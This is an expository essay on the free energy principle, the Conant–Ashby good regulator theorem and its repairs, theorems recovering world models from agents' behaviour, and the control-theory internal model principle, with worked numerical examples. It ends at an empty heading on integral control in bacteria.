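# Must a system's internal states infer the outside world? The free energy principle and its roots in cybernetics and control theory

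## What does it mean to say that internal states must infer external states?

The free energy principle is a mathematical framework for describing systems that keep their form over time. Its chief author is Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. It began as a theory of the brain, but its later, more general version covers anything with a lasting boundary, from a bacterium to a person and, on some readings, a stone. Its central claim is that the inside of such a thing can be read as inferring what lies outside, as if it held beliefs about its surroundings and revised them when evidence crossed the boundary. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) puts this very strongly, stating that anything that persists with a given structure must carry a statistical model of its environment.

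"Infer" and "must" each have more than one meaning in this literature, and the claim is much easier to defend under some meanings than others.

### A cell and its blanket

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) sorts the variables of a cell and its surroundings into four groups. If a single cell lives in a medium whose sugar supply changes, the external states (η) belong to the medium, and the one that matters here is how much sugar it holds. The internal states (μ) are the concentrations and reactions inside the cell. The sensory states (s) and active states (a) lie between the external and internal states. The sensory states are at the surface of the membrane, where receptors detect sugar. The active states include the protein filaments under the membrane that change the cell's shape and move it.

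Influence runs in a loop. The medium affects the cell's receptors, the receptors affect the chemistry inside the cell, the chemistry drives the filaments, and the filaments move the cell to another part of the medium. Under this division, the medium and the chemistry cannot affect each other directly.

Sensory and active states together make up the blanket states, b = (s, a). The name comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the Markov blanket for a practical purpose. As Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, describe it, he wanted to identify every variable that bears on an inference about some chosen variables. The idea rests on conditional independence: η and μ are conditionally independent given b if, for someone who already knows b, learning μ adds nothing about η, and the other way round. Parr, Da Costa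 and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, write the condition in its simplest form:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Suppose, ignoring movement for now, that a cell's medium is rich in sugar half the time and poor the other half. A receptor holds sugar with probability 0.8 in a rich medium and 0.2 in a poor one. An enzyme inside the cell is active with probability 0.9 when the receptor holds sugar and 0.1 when it is empty. The enzyme is then active 74% of the time in a rich medium and 26% of the time in a poor one, so observing it gives some information about the medium. But an observer who already knows that the receptor holds sugar learns nothing more about the medium from the enzyme, which is active with probability 0.9 in either medium. The same is true when the receptor is known to be empty, so the receptor is a Markov blanket between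 the enzyme and the medium.

The inside and outside of a blanket can still be strongly correlated, provided that all of the correlation passes through the blanket.

The statistical condition, conditional independence, is a property of a probability distribution, and a membrane that prevents direct contact does not automatically produce it. Friston and colleagues use further mathematical conditions to conclude that variables that do not influence each other directly are independent given the blanket, and critics have challenged that step in particular.

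### Bayes' rule, surprisal and free energy

Inference here means Bayesian inference, the revision of probabilities in the light of an observation. Write o for the observation, which for the cell is the state of its receptor. Bayes' rule is

p(η | o) = p(o | η) p(η) / p(o)

The prior p(η) is the probability of each external state before the observation, and the posterior p(η | o) is its probability afterwards. The likelihood p(o | η) is the probability of the observation given each external state. The overall probability of the observation, p(o), is summed over all the external states that might have caused it.

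In the example, the medium is equally likely to be rich or poor. The probability of the reading "receptor holds sugar" is 0.8 in a rich medium and 0.2 in a poor one, so its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The posterior probability that the medium is rich, given this reading, is therefore (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.8.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, here −ln p(o) = −ln 0.5 = 0.693. A certain reading has a surprisal of zero, and a reading with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of about 4.6. Surprisal matters to a theory of how things persist because its long-run average is entropy, which measures how widely a system's states scatter. A cell that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states, so its average surprisal stays low.

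The trouble with surprisal is that computing p(o) means adding up over every possible cause. That is trivial with two causes and hopeless with very many. Variational free energy is a way round this. Start with any belief q(η), meaning any assignment of probabilities to the external states, good or bad, and define

F = KL[q(η) || p(η | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of ln[q(η) / p(η | o)]. It measures how far the belief is from the exact posterior. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. The numbers for the cell's reading are as follows.

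| Belief that the medium is rich | Divergence from the posterior | Surprisal | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 0.693 | 1.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | 0.094 | 0.693 | 0.787 |

Before the reading, the right belief is 0.5. If the belief stays there after the reading, F exceeds the surprisal by 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223, so F is 0.916. F falls to the surprisal when the belief moves to the exact posterior, 0.8, and rises again if the belief goes further, to 0.95.

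F can be computed without first knowing the posterior, because it also equals the average under q of ln q(η) − ln p(η, o). This version contains only the belief and the joint probabilities of cause and reading, here 0.4 and 0.1. With q = 0.5 it gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is 0.916 again. A process that reduces F will therefore end at the posterior without calculating p(o). Statisticians and machine-learning researchers routinely use this method, which they call variational Bayes.

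Changing beliefs cannot bring F below 0.693. That requires a more probable reading, which the system must get by acting on the world or moving through it. Active states play this role in the theory.

To apply this to the cell, the free energy principle replaces o with the blanket states and ties the belief to the internal states, writing it as q_μ(η) instead of q(η). Each internal state (or, in most versions, each average or most likely one) then stands for a belief about the outside. Some versions also include the internal states in the surprisal term. What the claim that internal states infer external states amounts to therefore depends on what "stands for" means.

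### Correlating, being describable as inferring, and inferring

The weakest interpretation, the correlational claim, is that internal states correlate with external ones. The enzyme satisfies it, being active 74% of the time in one medium and 26% in the other, and so does the mercury in a thermometer. One can check this claim by measurement, as Friston (2013) did in *Life as we know it* with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 interacting particles. He reasoned that if the internal states encode probabilities about external ones, one should be able to predict external states from internal ones. For five of the 82 external particles, the prediction beat the best result from a control analysis in which he ran the external motion backwards in time. That is decent evidence of correlation, but the enzyme would pass the same test.

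A stronger claim, the descriptive one, is that an observer can assign a belief to each internal state so that the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. The enzyme satisfies this claim too. When the receptor holds sugar, the enzyme's average activity is 0.9 and the exact posterior probability of a rich medium is 0.8. When the receptor is empty, the figures are 0.1 and 0.2. If the observer reads an average activity of 0.9 as the belief "rich, with probability 0.8" and an average of 0.1 as "rich, with probability 0.2", the enzyme's average activity tracks the correct posterior exactly. The observer can supply this reading without finding anything in the cell that computes a probability.

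Proponents have often worded the principle as a descriptive claim. In 2013 Friston wrote that internal states "will appear to" engage in Bayesian inference, and his 2019 monograph, *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, presents a principle that allows one to interpret internal states as making inferences. Friston and colleagues stated explicitly in 2022 that they stipulate the correspondence between internal states and beliefs. Even the descriptive claim needs more than a Markov blanket. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), a computational test of the blanket condition, lists a further requirement: a smooth map must relate the average internal state to the average external state, given the blanket. In the enzyme example, this synchronisation map takes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2.

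The strongest claim is that the cell literally carries out inference. Something in it works as a prior, something works as evidence, and the two combine to produce a revised estimate. This would be true even if no one had ever described the cell that way. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) comes close to this claim when it summarizes the theory, describing the behaviour that keeps a thing in existence as equivalent to a process in which internal states infer external ones.

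Ramstead and colleagues would reject the distinction between the descriptive and literal claims. They think there is no meaningful way, without breaking open the blanket, to tell a system that performs approximate Bayesian inference from one that only looks as if it does. They also use "belief" to mean only a probability distribution, without the meaning or truth conditions of a person's beliefs. This makes the literal claim much weaker than it sounds. It could still be false, and the enzyme is a reason to doubt it, because the description fits an enzyme so easily.

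### Two meanings of "must"

"Must" can describe a requirement that might not be met, as in "a bridge must carry its load", or something that cannot be otherwise, as in "the angles of a flat triangle must add up to 180 degrees".

In the older results about regulators, "must" expresses a requirement for regulating well. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claim that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must share the structure of the system it regulates. A regulator can fail to meet this requirement, but it will then regulate badly or be more complicated than necessary.

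In the current form of the free energy principle, "must" expresses mathematical necessity, as it does when we say that the angles of a flat triangle must add up to 180 degrees. Friston and colleagues write that many theories in biology ask what things must do in order to exist, whereas theirs asks what things must do given that they exist. The inference is meant to follow mathematically from a definition of what a thing is. Every "thing" must then perform it, and a system without the right kind of internal states does not count as a "thing" under the definition. Friston and colleagues accept that observation therefore cannot refute the principle as a piece of mathematics, and can only bear on whether a particular class of real systems fits the definition.

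Friston did not always use the word in this way. Before 2013 he argued that a system must minimise free energy to stay alive, because otherwise the entropy of its sensory states would grow without limit. The 2013 paper calls this argument somewhat tautological and reverses it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy.

The reversal made the principle far more general, but it also removed an explanation. When a model of its surroundings was a requirement for a cell or a brain, the principle could help to explain why it had one, since it would do worse without it. Ramstead and colleagues allow that the model is now a consequence that holds equally of stones, so the principle cannot explain this any more. They regard the change as a virtue, because it treats living and lifeless things under the same physics.

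The two distinctions are independent, so any pairing is possible. One can hold, for example, that correlation is a requirement for good regulation, or that literal inference is a consequence of existing. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) summarises the 2013 argument as the claim that internal states "necessarily appear to engage in" Bayesian inference. This combines "must" in the triangle's sense, as a consequence, with the descriptive claim about inference. The result is weaker than the literal claim, but it is still a strong claim to prove.

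### Where the claim came from

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. Much of his work concerned how an organism or a device keeps a few vital quantities steady while its surroundings vary. The good regulator theorem, in his 1970 paper with Roger Conant, came out of that work. The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham reached a related result in 1976. Under their internal model principle, a controller that cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever generates them. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) traces Conant and Ashby's idea through the internal model principle to some of the work on free energy.

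*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) describes two phases in the development of Friston's theory. From 2006, he argued informally that a brain must keep its entropy low but cannot compute that entropy, so it instead reduces free energy, which it can compute. From 2013, he restated the idea in the mathematics of randomly fluctuating systems, added the Markov blanket, and extended the claim from brains to anything that persists and has such a blanket.

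Proponents of the free energy principle themselves link it to Ashby. The 2013 paper describes its result as "exactly consistent with the good regulator theorem". In 2019 Friston went further and offered his physics as a foundation for that theorem. Millidge and colleagues, who are more reserved about the theory, also see it as an extension of Ashby's idea. But Ashby's "must" is a requirement for regulating well, whereas Friston's is a consequence of existing, so proving either claim would not prove the other.

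## What did Conant and Ashby prove about regulators, and can the theorem be repaired?

Ashby's first general result about regulators, from the 1950s, concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. He called it the law of requisite variety. "Variety" here means the number of distinct states something can take.

Suppose any of four disturbances can affect a system, and a regulator has up to four responses. Each pairing of disturbance and response produces one of four outcomes.

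| Disturbance | Response R1 | Response R2 | Response R3 | Response R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the regulator has only R1, all four outcomes occur. If it also has R2, it can respond to D1 and D3 with R1 and to D2 and D4 with R2. D1 and D2 then lead to outcome 1, and D3 and D4 lead to outcome 3. No other use of R1 and R2 leaves fewer than two outcomes. The regulator needs all four responses to hold the outcome at 1 whatever the disturbance.

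The limit arises because no outcome appears twice in the same column. If k responses are used for m disturbances, at least one response must be used for m/k or more of them, and each of those disturbances leads to a different outcome. So there are at least m/k different outcomes. When the disturbances have probabilities, the corresponding limit is H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R), where H(Z), H(D) and H(R) are the entropies of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses.

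Ashby's slogan for this was "only variety can destroy variety". Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, take the law to mean that regulator and system should have similar variety, and warn against a regulator with far more states than the system. The counting argument supports only a lower limit on the regulator's variety, because a regulator can ignore any responses it doesn't need.

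The law does not specify which response should go with which disturbance, or whether the right pairing makes the regulator a model of anything. Conant and Ashby addressed both questions in their 1970 paper.

### The 1970 theorem

In Conant and Ashby's setup, disturbances D act on a system with states S (unrelated to the sensory states s). The regulator produces responses R, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. Some outcomes are good. In their example, a hunter fires at a pheasant. D includes the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, S covers the motion of bird and gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and the good outcomes are the hits.

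Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z), as small as possible. This definition works even for outcomes we can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But entropy measures how constant an outcome is, not how good it is, so a hunter who always shoots just behind the bird counts as a perfect regulator because his outcome entropy is zero.

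Conant and Ashby take as given the probabilities of the system's states, p(S), and the table that determines Z from R and S. A regulator is then a set of conditional probabilities p(R | S), which give the chance of each response in each state.

The main step is a lemma that, in an optimal regulator, all responses with positive probability in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state the regulator sometimes gave a response leading to outcome 1 and sometimes one leading to outcome 2. Say that, over all states, outcome 1 has probability 0.6 and outcome 2 has probability 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.673. If the regulator gave the first response more often in that state, the probabilities might become 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy would fall to 0.611. Entropy always falls when probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one, so the original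 regulator was not optimal.

The theorem follows because, if several responses in a state all lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them without changing H(Z). Doing this for every state leaves exactly one response per state, so R is a function of S. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator. They conclude that its responses are the system's states "as seen through a mapping", and that the regulator is a model in this sense.

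For example, let S be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let R also be 0, 1 or 2, and let the outcome be the remainder when S + R is divided by 3.

| State S | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that always responds with 0 leaves the outcome equal to S, with an entropy of ln 3, or 1.099. The rule R = −S (again taking remainders) gives responses of 0, 2 and 1 to states 0, 1 and 2. The outcome is then always 0, so its entropy is zero. Each state gets its own response, so anyone could work out the state from the response alone. It seems fair to call this regulator a model of the system, though a very simple one.

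Now change the table, keeping the states equally likely.

| State S | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The response 0 now produces the outcome 0 in every state, so a regulator that always gives this response is optimal. Its response is a constant function of S, so the theorem applies, but the "model" has only one state and carries no information about the system.

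### What the proof does not show

Conant and Ashby acknowledged one gap between their theorem and their paper's title. Some optimal regulators are not models, and the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. The mathematician John Baez pointed out the same gap in a 2016 blog post. Simplicity is a weak condition here, since it only rules out needless randomness. In the second table, a regulator that tosses a coin in state 0 to choose between R = 0 and R = 1 is optimal, but the coin toss keeps it from counting as a model. Four rules without a coin also give the outcome 0 every time, and Conant and Ashby's definition treats all four as equally simple, including the one that picks the same R in every state.

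Wentworth (2021) raises a more serious problem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Conant and Ashby's paper introduces a regulator that receives some information about the disturbance, but the proof uses p(R | S), which lets the response depend directly on the system's true state, as if the regulator had full information about it. Conant and Ashby knew that this is often unrealistic. They describe a cow whose brain raises heat production when its blood cools, and note that such regulation can never be perfect because the error must occur before it can be corrected. They preferred regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance, such as the cow's skin sensing cold air, though even the skin gives only partial information.

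The theorem's conclusion is rather empty when the regulator observes the system's state S directly, because the regulator can satisfy the theorem by copying S to its output without inferring anything. Wentworth shows that the result is more meaningful if the regulator instead receives data X that determines S exactly. The simplest optimal response still depends only on S, so the regulator behaves like one that first reconstructs S from X and then discards X.

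A system can behave like such a regulator without working like one internally. A printed table that lists a response for every possible X would behave the same way, even though S appears nowhere in it.

A regulator can *be* a model of a system, meaning that its states are a simplified copy (a homomorphic image) of the system's states and of how they change. It can also *have* a model, meaning that one can assign its states beliefs about the system that change as consistent reasoning would require. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that a good regulator is a model in the first sense, but they showed only part of this, because their proof matches responses to states and leaves out how the states change over time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do not accept a deterministic rule as meaningful evidence of a model at all.

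### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth's repair first deals with partial observation. He replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility, so that each pair of state and response has a value u(S, R). After receiving the data X, the best response is the one that maximises

Σ_S P(S | X) u(S, R)

This sum depends on the data only through the posterior P(S | X). Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem. A regulator without needless complexity will respond to both in the same way, so its response is a function of the posterior.

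This argument depends on the change from entropy to utility. Under expected utility, the regulator can choose the best response to each observation separately, but entropy depends on all the outcomes together. In the first table of states above, R = 0 is a good response to state 0 only if the responses to states 1 and 2 also produce the outcome 0. Wentworth says he does not know whether the result holds for entropy.

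The posterior determines the response, but different posteriors can lead to the same response. Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain 60% likely or 90% likely. To force the regulator to keep the whole posterior, Wentworth adds two more conditions. First, information arrives in two rounds, X and later Y, and the regulator can carry forward only a summary M of X, which is the information bottleneck. Second, Y reveals which decision the regulator faces.

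Suppose a trader sees one of four equally likely skies in the morning. By evening, her only reminder of it is a short note. Someone then offers her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains the next day. She should buy it if the probability of rain is higher than the ticket's price.

| Morning sky | Probability of rain | Ticket at 0.50 | Ticket at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2 | refuse | refuse |
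| Hazy | 0.6 | buy | refuse |
| Rippled | 0.6 | buy | refuse |
| Black | 0.9 | buy | buy |

If the price is always 0.50, the note needs only two possible entries, one for a clear sky and one for the rest, and its entropy is 0.562. If the price may be either 0.50 or 0.75, the trader must distinguish posteriors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The best short note then has three possible entries, one for each posterior, and an entropy of 1.040. Writing down the sky itself would take four entries and raise the entropy to 1.386, but would not earn her any more.

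The general proof has the same two halves. If two observations give the same posterior, the best plan for every later decision is the same, so a summary that distinguished them would carry useless information. If they give different posteriors, and the range of later decisions is rich enough, at least one decision calls for different responses, which the regulator can give only if M differs. So M is the same for two observations exactly when their posteriors are the same, and in this sense the optimal minimal summary is the Bayesian posterior.

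Wentworth's most important assumption concerns later decisions. For any two different posteriors that can arise, some possible Y must make the best response differ. If the ticket always costs 0.50, the trader still decides optimally, gets her information in two rounds and keeps her note as short as possible, but the note does not distinguish 0.6 from 0.9, because both call for the same decision. The requirement that the note be as short as possible removes any information beyond the posterior. Without it, she could simply record what she saw of the sky.

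This is much closer to having a model than anything in the 1970 proof. But the note can use any three marks, and the number 0.6 need not appear on it. The result also covers only regulators that are perfectly optimal and waste no memory, with no guarantee for one that comes close. For example, if tickets at 0.75 were rare, a trader who ignored the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 would lose very little.

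Computational mechanics, a theory of complex systems, uses a grouping closely related to that of the hazy and rippled skies: it groups past observations that give the same forecast of the future. In *Requisite Complexity*, a modern commentary on the 1970 paper, the physicist James Crutchfield connects the paper with computational mechanics, information theory and nonlinear dynamics. He keeps the paper's ambition to understand control and communication in general, and presents today's research on complex systems as reviving and extending cybernetics.

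### Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a theorem that holds even for imperfect agents. It also covers how the world changes, which Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof left out.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy, a rule that maps the history so far and a goal to an action.

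Goals can be simple, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the next step. They can also be sequences of such sub-goals, or choices between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The only assumption about the agent is that it is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ = 0 for a perfect agent.

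The policy reveals a transition probability through the agent's choice between two ways of achieving a goal. An action taken in a given state has probability p of leading to a particular next state, which counts as a success. The agent can achieve the goal either by starting with one action and then getting at most k successes in N attempts, or by starting with a different action and then getting more than k. The first action shows which alternative the agent is pursuing. If p is 0.3 and N is 10, the chances are as follows.

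| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

A perfect agent pursues "more than k" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and switches at k = 3. The switch happens at the median number of successes, which is close to Np. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from this k and divide by N to estimate p, which gives 0.25. With 100 attempts, the switch happens at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Repeating the procedure for every action and every pair of states recovers all the probabilities from the policy alone.

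An imperfect agent blurs the switch. If δ is 0.4, the agent may pursue an alternative whose chance is as low as 60% of the better one. At k = 2 the worse alternative has 62% of the better one's chance, so the agent may switch one step early. At k = 3 the figure is 54%, and it can wait no longer. A standard inequality for the tails of a distribution (Chebyshev's) turns this into a general limit on how far the switch can stray. Since N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1, the error in the estimate is at most

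√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.153 at depth 21 and 0.048 at depth 201. Even for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.046 at depth 2,001. The bound is weakest for rare transitions, where a small absolute error can be many times the true probability.

The threshold k plays the same role as the ticket price in the previous example. At each value of k, the right decision is different for some values of p than for others, so an agent that decides well across the whole range of k has to treat different values of p differently.

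Richens and colleagues contrast this with short-horizon agents, all of whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. They prove that even a perfect policy for such goals puts no limit on any transition probability. For example, if all actions in an environment have the same effects, every policy is optimal for these goals whatever the probabilities are, so we cannot infer the probabilities from the policy. In a less uniform environment, such an agent still needs to know which action is most likely to bring about each result, but that takes much less information than a world model contains.

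The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues note that it does not show how, or whether, the agent uses this information for planning. An enormous table of goals and actions would satisfy the theorem just as a system that plans would. Richens and colleagues also contrast their result with older theorems that assign beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent. One may be able to assign a world model even to an agent that acts at random, but that model would reveal nothing about the world. The procedure Richens and colleagues use recovers the environment's actual probabilities, so an observer cannot make the model up.

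They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities are listed below.

| Maximum goal depth | After 500 steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
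| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked well, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice.

The experiment is weaker evidence that competence produces a model. As an appendix explains, the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The procedure had no access to those estimates, but the agents already had them. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 pairs of state and action, an agent tries each pair about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. This is roughly the error that remains at the greatest depths, which is consistent with the procedure having recovered the agents' own estimates. The experiment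 shows that a model can be recovered from behaviour, but testing whether one arises without being designed in would require agents built without a model.

### Extensions from 2026

Two papers from 2026 change the assumptions of this theorem. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) first allows the agent to act at random. The result still holds if δ is below one half, with a somewhat larger error. It fails at one half because an agent could then be competent enough by tossing a coin between the two alternatives every time, and its behaviour would contain no information about p.

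Cifuentes also makes the goals much simpler. With ten attempts, the either-or goals above cover all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. Each of his goals uses only two sequences, such as one success or a run of failures. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (a chance of 0.343) to a single success, but prefers the single success to four failures in a row (0.240). Those two choices show that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues used goals of this form in their experiments, but with a weaker guarantee. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in their general bound.

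Cifuentes's extension to partial observation is the most relevant to systems behind a Markov blanket, but it is weaker than it sounds. The theorem still holds when the agent receives only imperfect observations, and even when every state looks the same to it, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent picks its first action according to which alternative is more likely. After that it can wander at random, possibly achieving the goal without any sign of having done so. Cifuentes concedes that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For example, if all observations are identical, the agent has nothing to tell apart. Goals of this kind are the relevant ones for a cell that only has to keep its own sensory states within limits, but he leaves open how much of the world one could recover from such an agent when its observations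 are not all identical.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that for any imperfect policy that depends only on the current state and the goal, and any δ below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which the policy falls short of the required success rate. Small weaknesses could add up, since an agent that does 99% as well as possible at one step does only about 37% as well as possible over a hundred such steps in a row.

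This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes a maximum depth in advance. But it weakens their remark that an agent with any δ below 1 must have an arbitrarily accurate model if its goals are deep enough, because imperfect agents of this type cannot keep δ fixed as their goals get deeper. The proof does not cover agents with memory, which is a large advantage in goals that require counting successes.

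Lu and colleagues therefore look for accuracy one transition at a time. If an agent performs well on goals that depend on a single transition, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.032 at n = 100, where the bound of Richens and colleagues is 0.069. At n = 1,000 it is larger than their bound, 0.027 against 0.022, because its second term does not shrink as n grows. The agent can be quite wrong about transitions that its goals never depend on. The certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check whether an agent knows something the tester already knows.

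### Persistence and the range of goals

In every result here that forces a model with real content, a range of goals does the forcing. Conant and Ashby ask for a single steady outcome, and one fixed response can sometimes provide it. Wentworth needs later decisions that separate every pair of posteriors, and Richens and colleagues need success at many goals that take several steps. (In the internal model principle, a whole class of disturbances plays a similar part.)

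Persistence alone amounts to at most one goal, staying within a certain range of states. A stone achieves it by being hard, which is the physical counterpart of the fixed response in the second table. Some surroundings make persistence more demanding. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal that might die if it failed at a new task would have to perform well without practice, and would then need a world model for the reasons their theorem gives. But that need would come from the variety of tasks the animal faces in its surroundings, and this variety can differ greatly between two things that last equally long.

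## What does the internal model principle of control theory require of a controller?

The internal model principle concerns a controller whose only goal is to bring an error to exactly zero and keep it there. The controller needs a model because it must cancel any disturbance of a given type, such as any constant push or any oscillation at a given frequency.

Francis and Wonham divide the problem into a plant, a controller and an exosystem. The plant is whatever needs controlling, such as an engine or a heated room, and the controller acts on it. The exosystem generates the disturbances, and neither the plant nor the controller can affect it. Regulation must also be robust, meaning that the error still goes to zero if the plant differs slightly from the one the controller was designed for. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975), Francis and Wonham proved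 that, for linear systems, robust regulation requires the controller to receive feedback about the error and the feedback loop to contain a model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances. Most later work cites their 1976 paper, *The internal model principle of control theory*.

### A controller that ends up holding the disturbance

A very small plant is enough to show why. Let x be the error, u the controller's action and d an unknown constant disturbance, with

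dx/dt = −x + u + d

Without control, x settles at d. Suppose d is 3. A controller that pushes back in proportion to the error, with u = −9x, turns the equation into dx/dt = −10x + 3, and the error settles at 0.3. Pushing harder, with u = −99x, reduces the error to 0.03. No controller of this kind can eliminate the error, because at zero error it would stop pushing and the disturbance would move x away again.

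Now give the controller a state z that adds up the error over time:

dz/dt = x, u = −2z

This system can come to rest only when x = 0, since otherwise z would still be changing. The plant is then at rest only if 2z = 3, so z = 1.5. The system does settle there, because differentiating the plant's equation gives d²x/dt² = −dx/dt − 2x, which describes a decaying oscillation. The controller senses only the error, not d, yet z always ends up at d/2.

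Engineers call this integral control. When the error is zero, the controller's equation is dz/dt = 0, which has the same form as the equation for a constant disturbance, dd/dt = 0. The principle's "model" is this shared equation, and the value 1.5 is only the model's current state.

The principle depends on the requirement of robustness. A second controller that measures d directly and sets u = −d cancels the disturbance perfectly without an integrator. But if the actuator weakens and delivers only 80% of u, this controller leaves an error of 0.6. The integral controller still brings the error to zero, with z settling at 1.875 instead of 1.5. An observer would therefore need to know the actuator's strength to read d from z, although the controller itself does not need this information.

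### Why an oscillation needs an oscillator

Suppose the disturbance is 3 sin t instead of 3. If the error is to stay at zero, u must equal −3 sin t from then on. But a controller that works by error feedback receives nothing while the error is zero, so it has to produce this oscillation by itself. An integrator can't do so, since without input it stays where it is. A suitable controller has two state variables:

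dz₁/dt = z₂, dz₂/dt = −z₁ + x, u = −2z₂

When x = 0, this is a harmonic oscillator with the same period as the disturbance, 2π. The error drives the oscillator until its amplitude and phase are right, and z₂ ends up equal to half the disturbance, 1.5 sin t. The different controllers have the following long-run errors, where the figure for the oscillation is the largest error in each cycle.

| Controller | Disturbance 3 | Disturbance 3 sin t |
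|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.12 |
| Proportional, u = −9x | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Integrator | 0 | 2.12 |
| Oscillator | 3 | 0 |

Each of the last two controllers works perfectly against one type of disturbance and no better than having no controller against the other. The oscillator's frequency must also be exactly right. If it is 10% too high, an error of about 0.28 remains. Feedback can set the amplitude and phase, but the designer (or evolution) has to supply the frequency in advance.

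The principle requires a model of the exosystem, not of the regulated system as in Conant and Ashby's title. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, knowledge of the plant helps a designer stabilise the loop, but the principle's necessity claim is only about the exosystem. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) treats these as separate tasks, building in a copy of the exosystem's dynamics and then stabilising the whole loop.

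Exactly zero error is a very hard requirement to meet in nonlinear systems. The review *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports a proof that no controller with finitely many state variables can keep the error at zero for a nonlinear plant under arbitrary perturbations. It recommends designs that accept a small error. The principle does not apply to a controller that is allowed a small error, such as the proportional controller with its error of 0.03.

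### Integral control in bacteria

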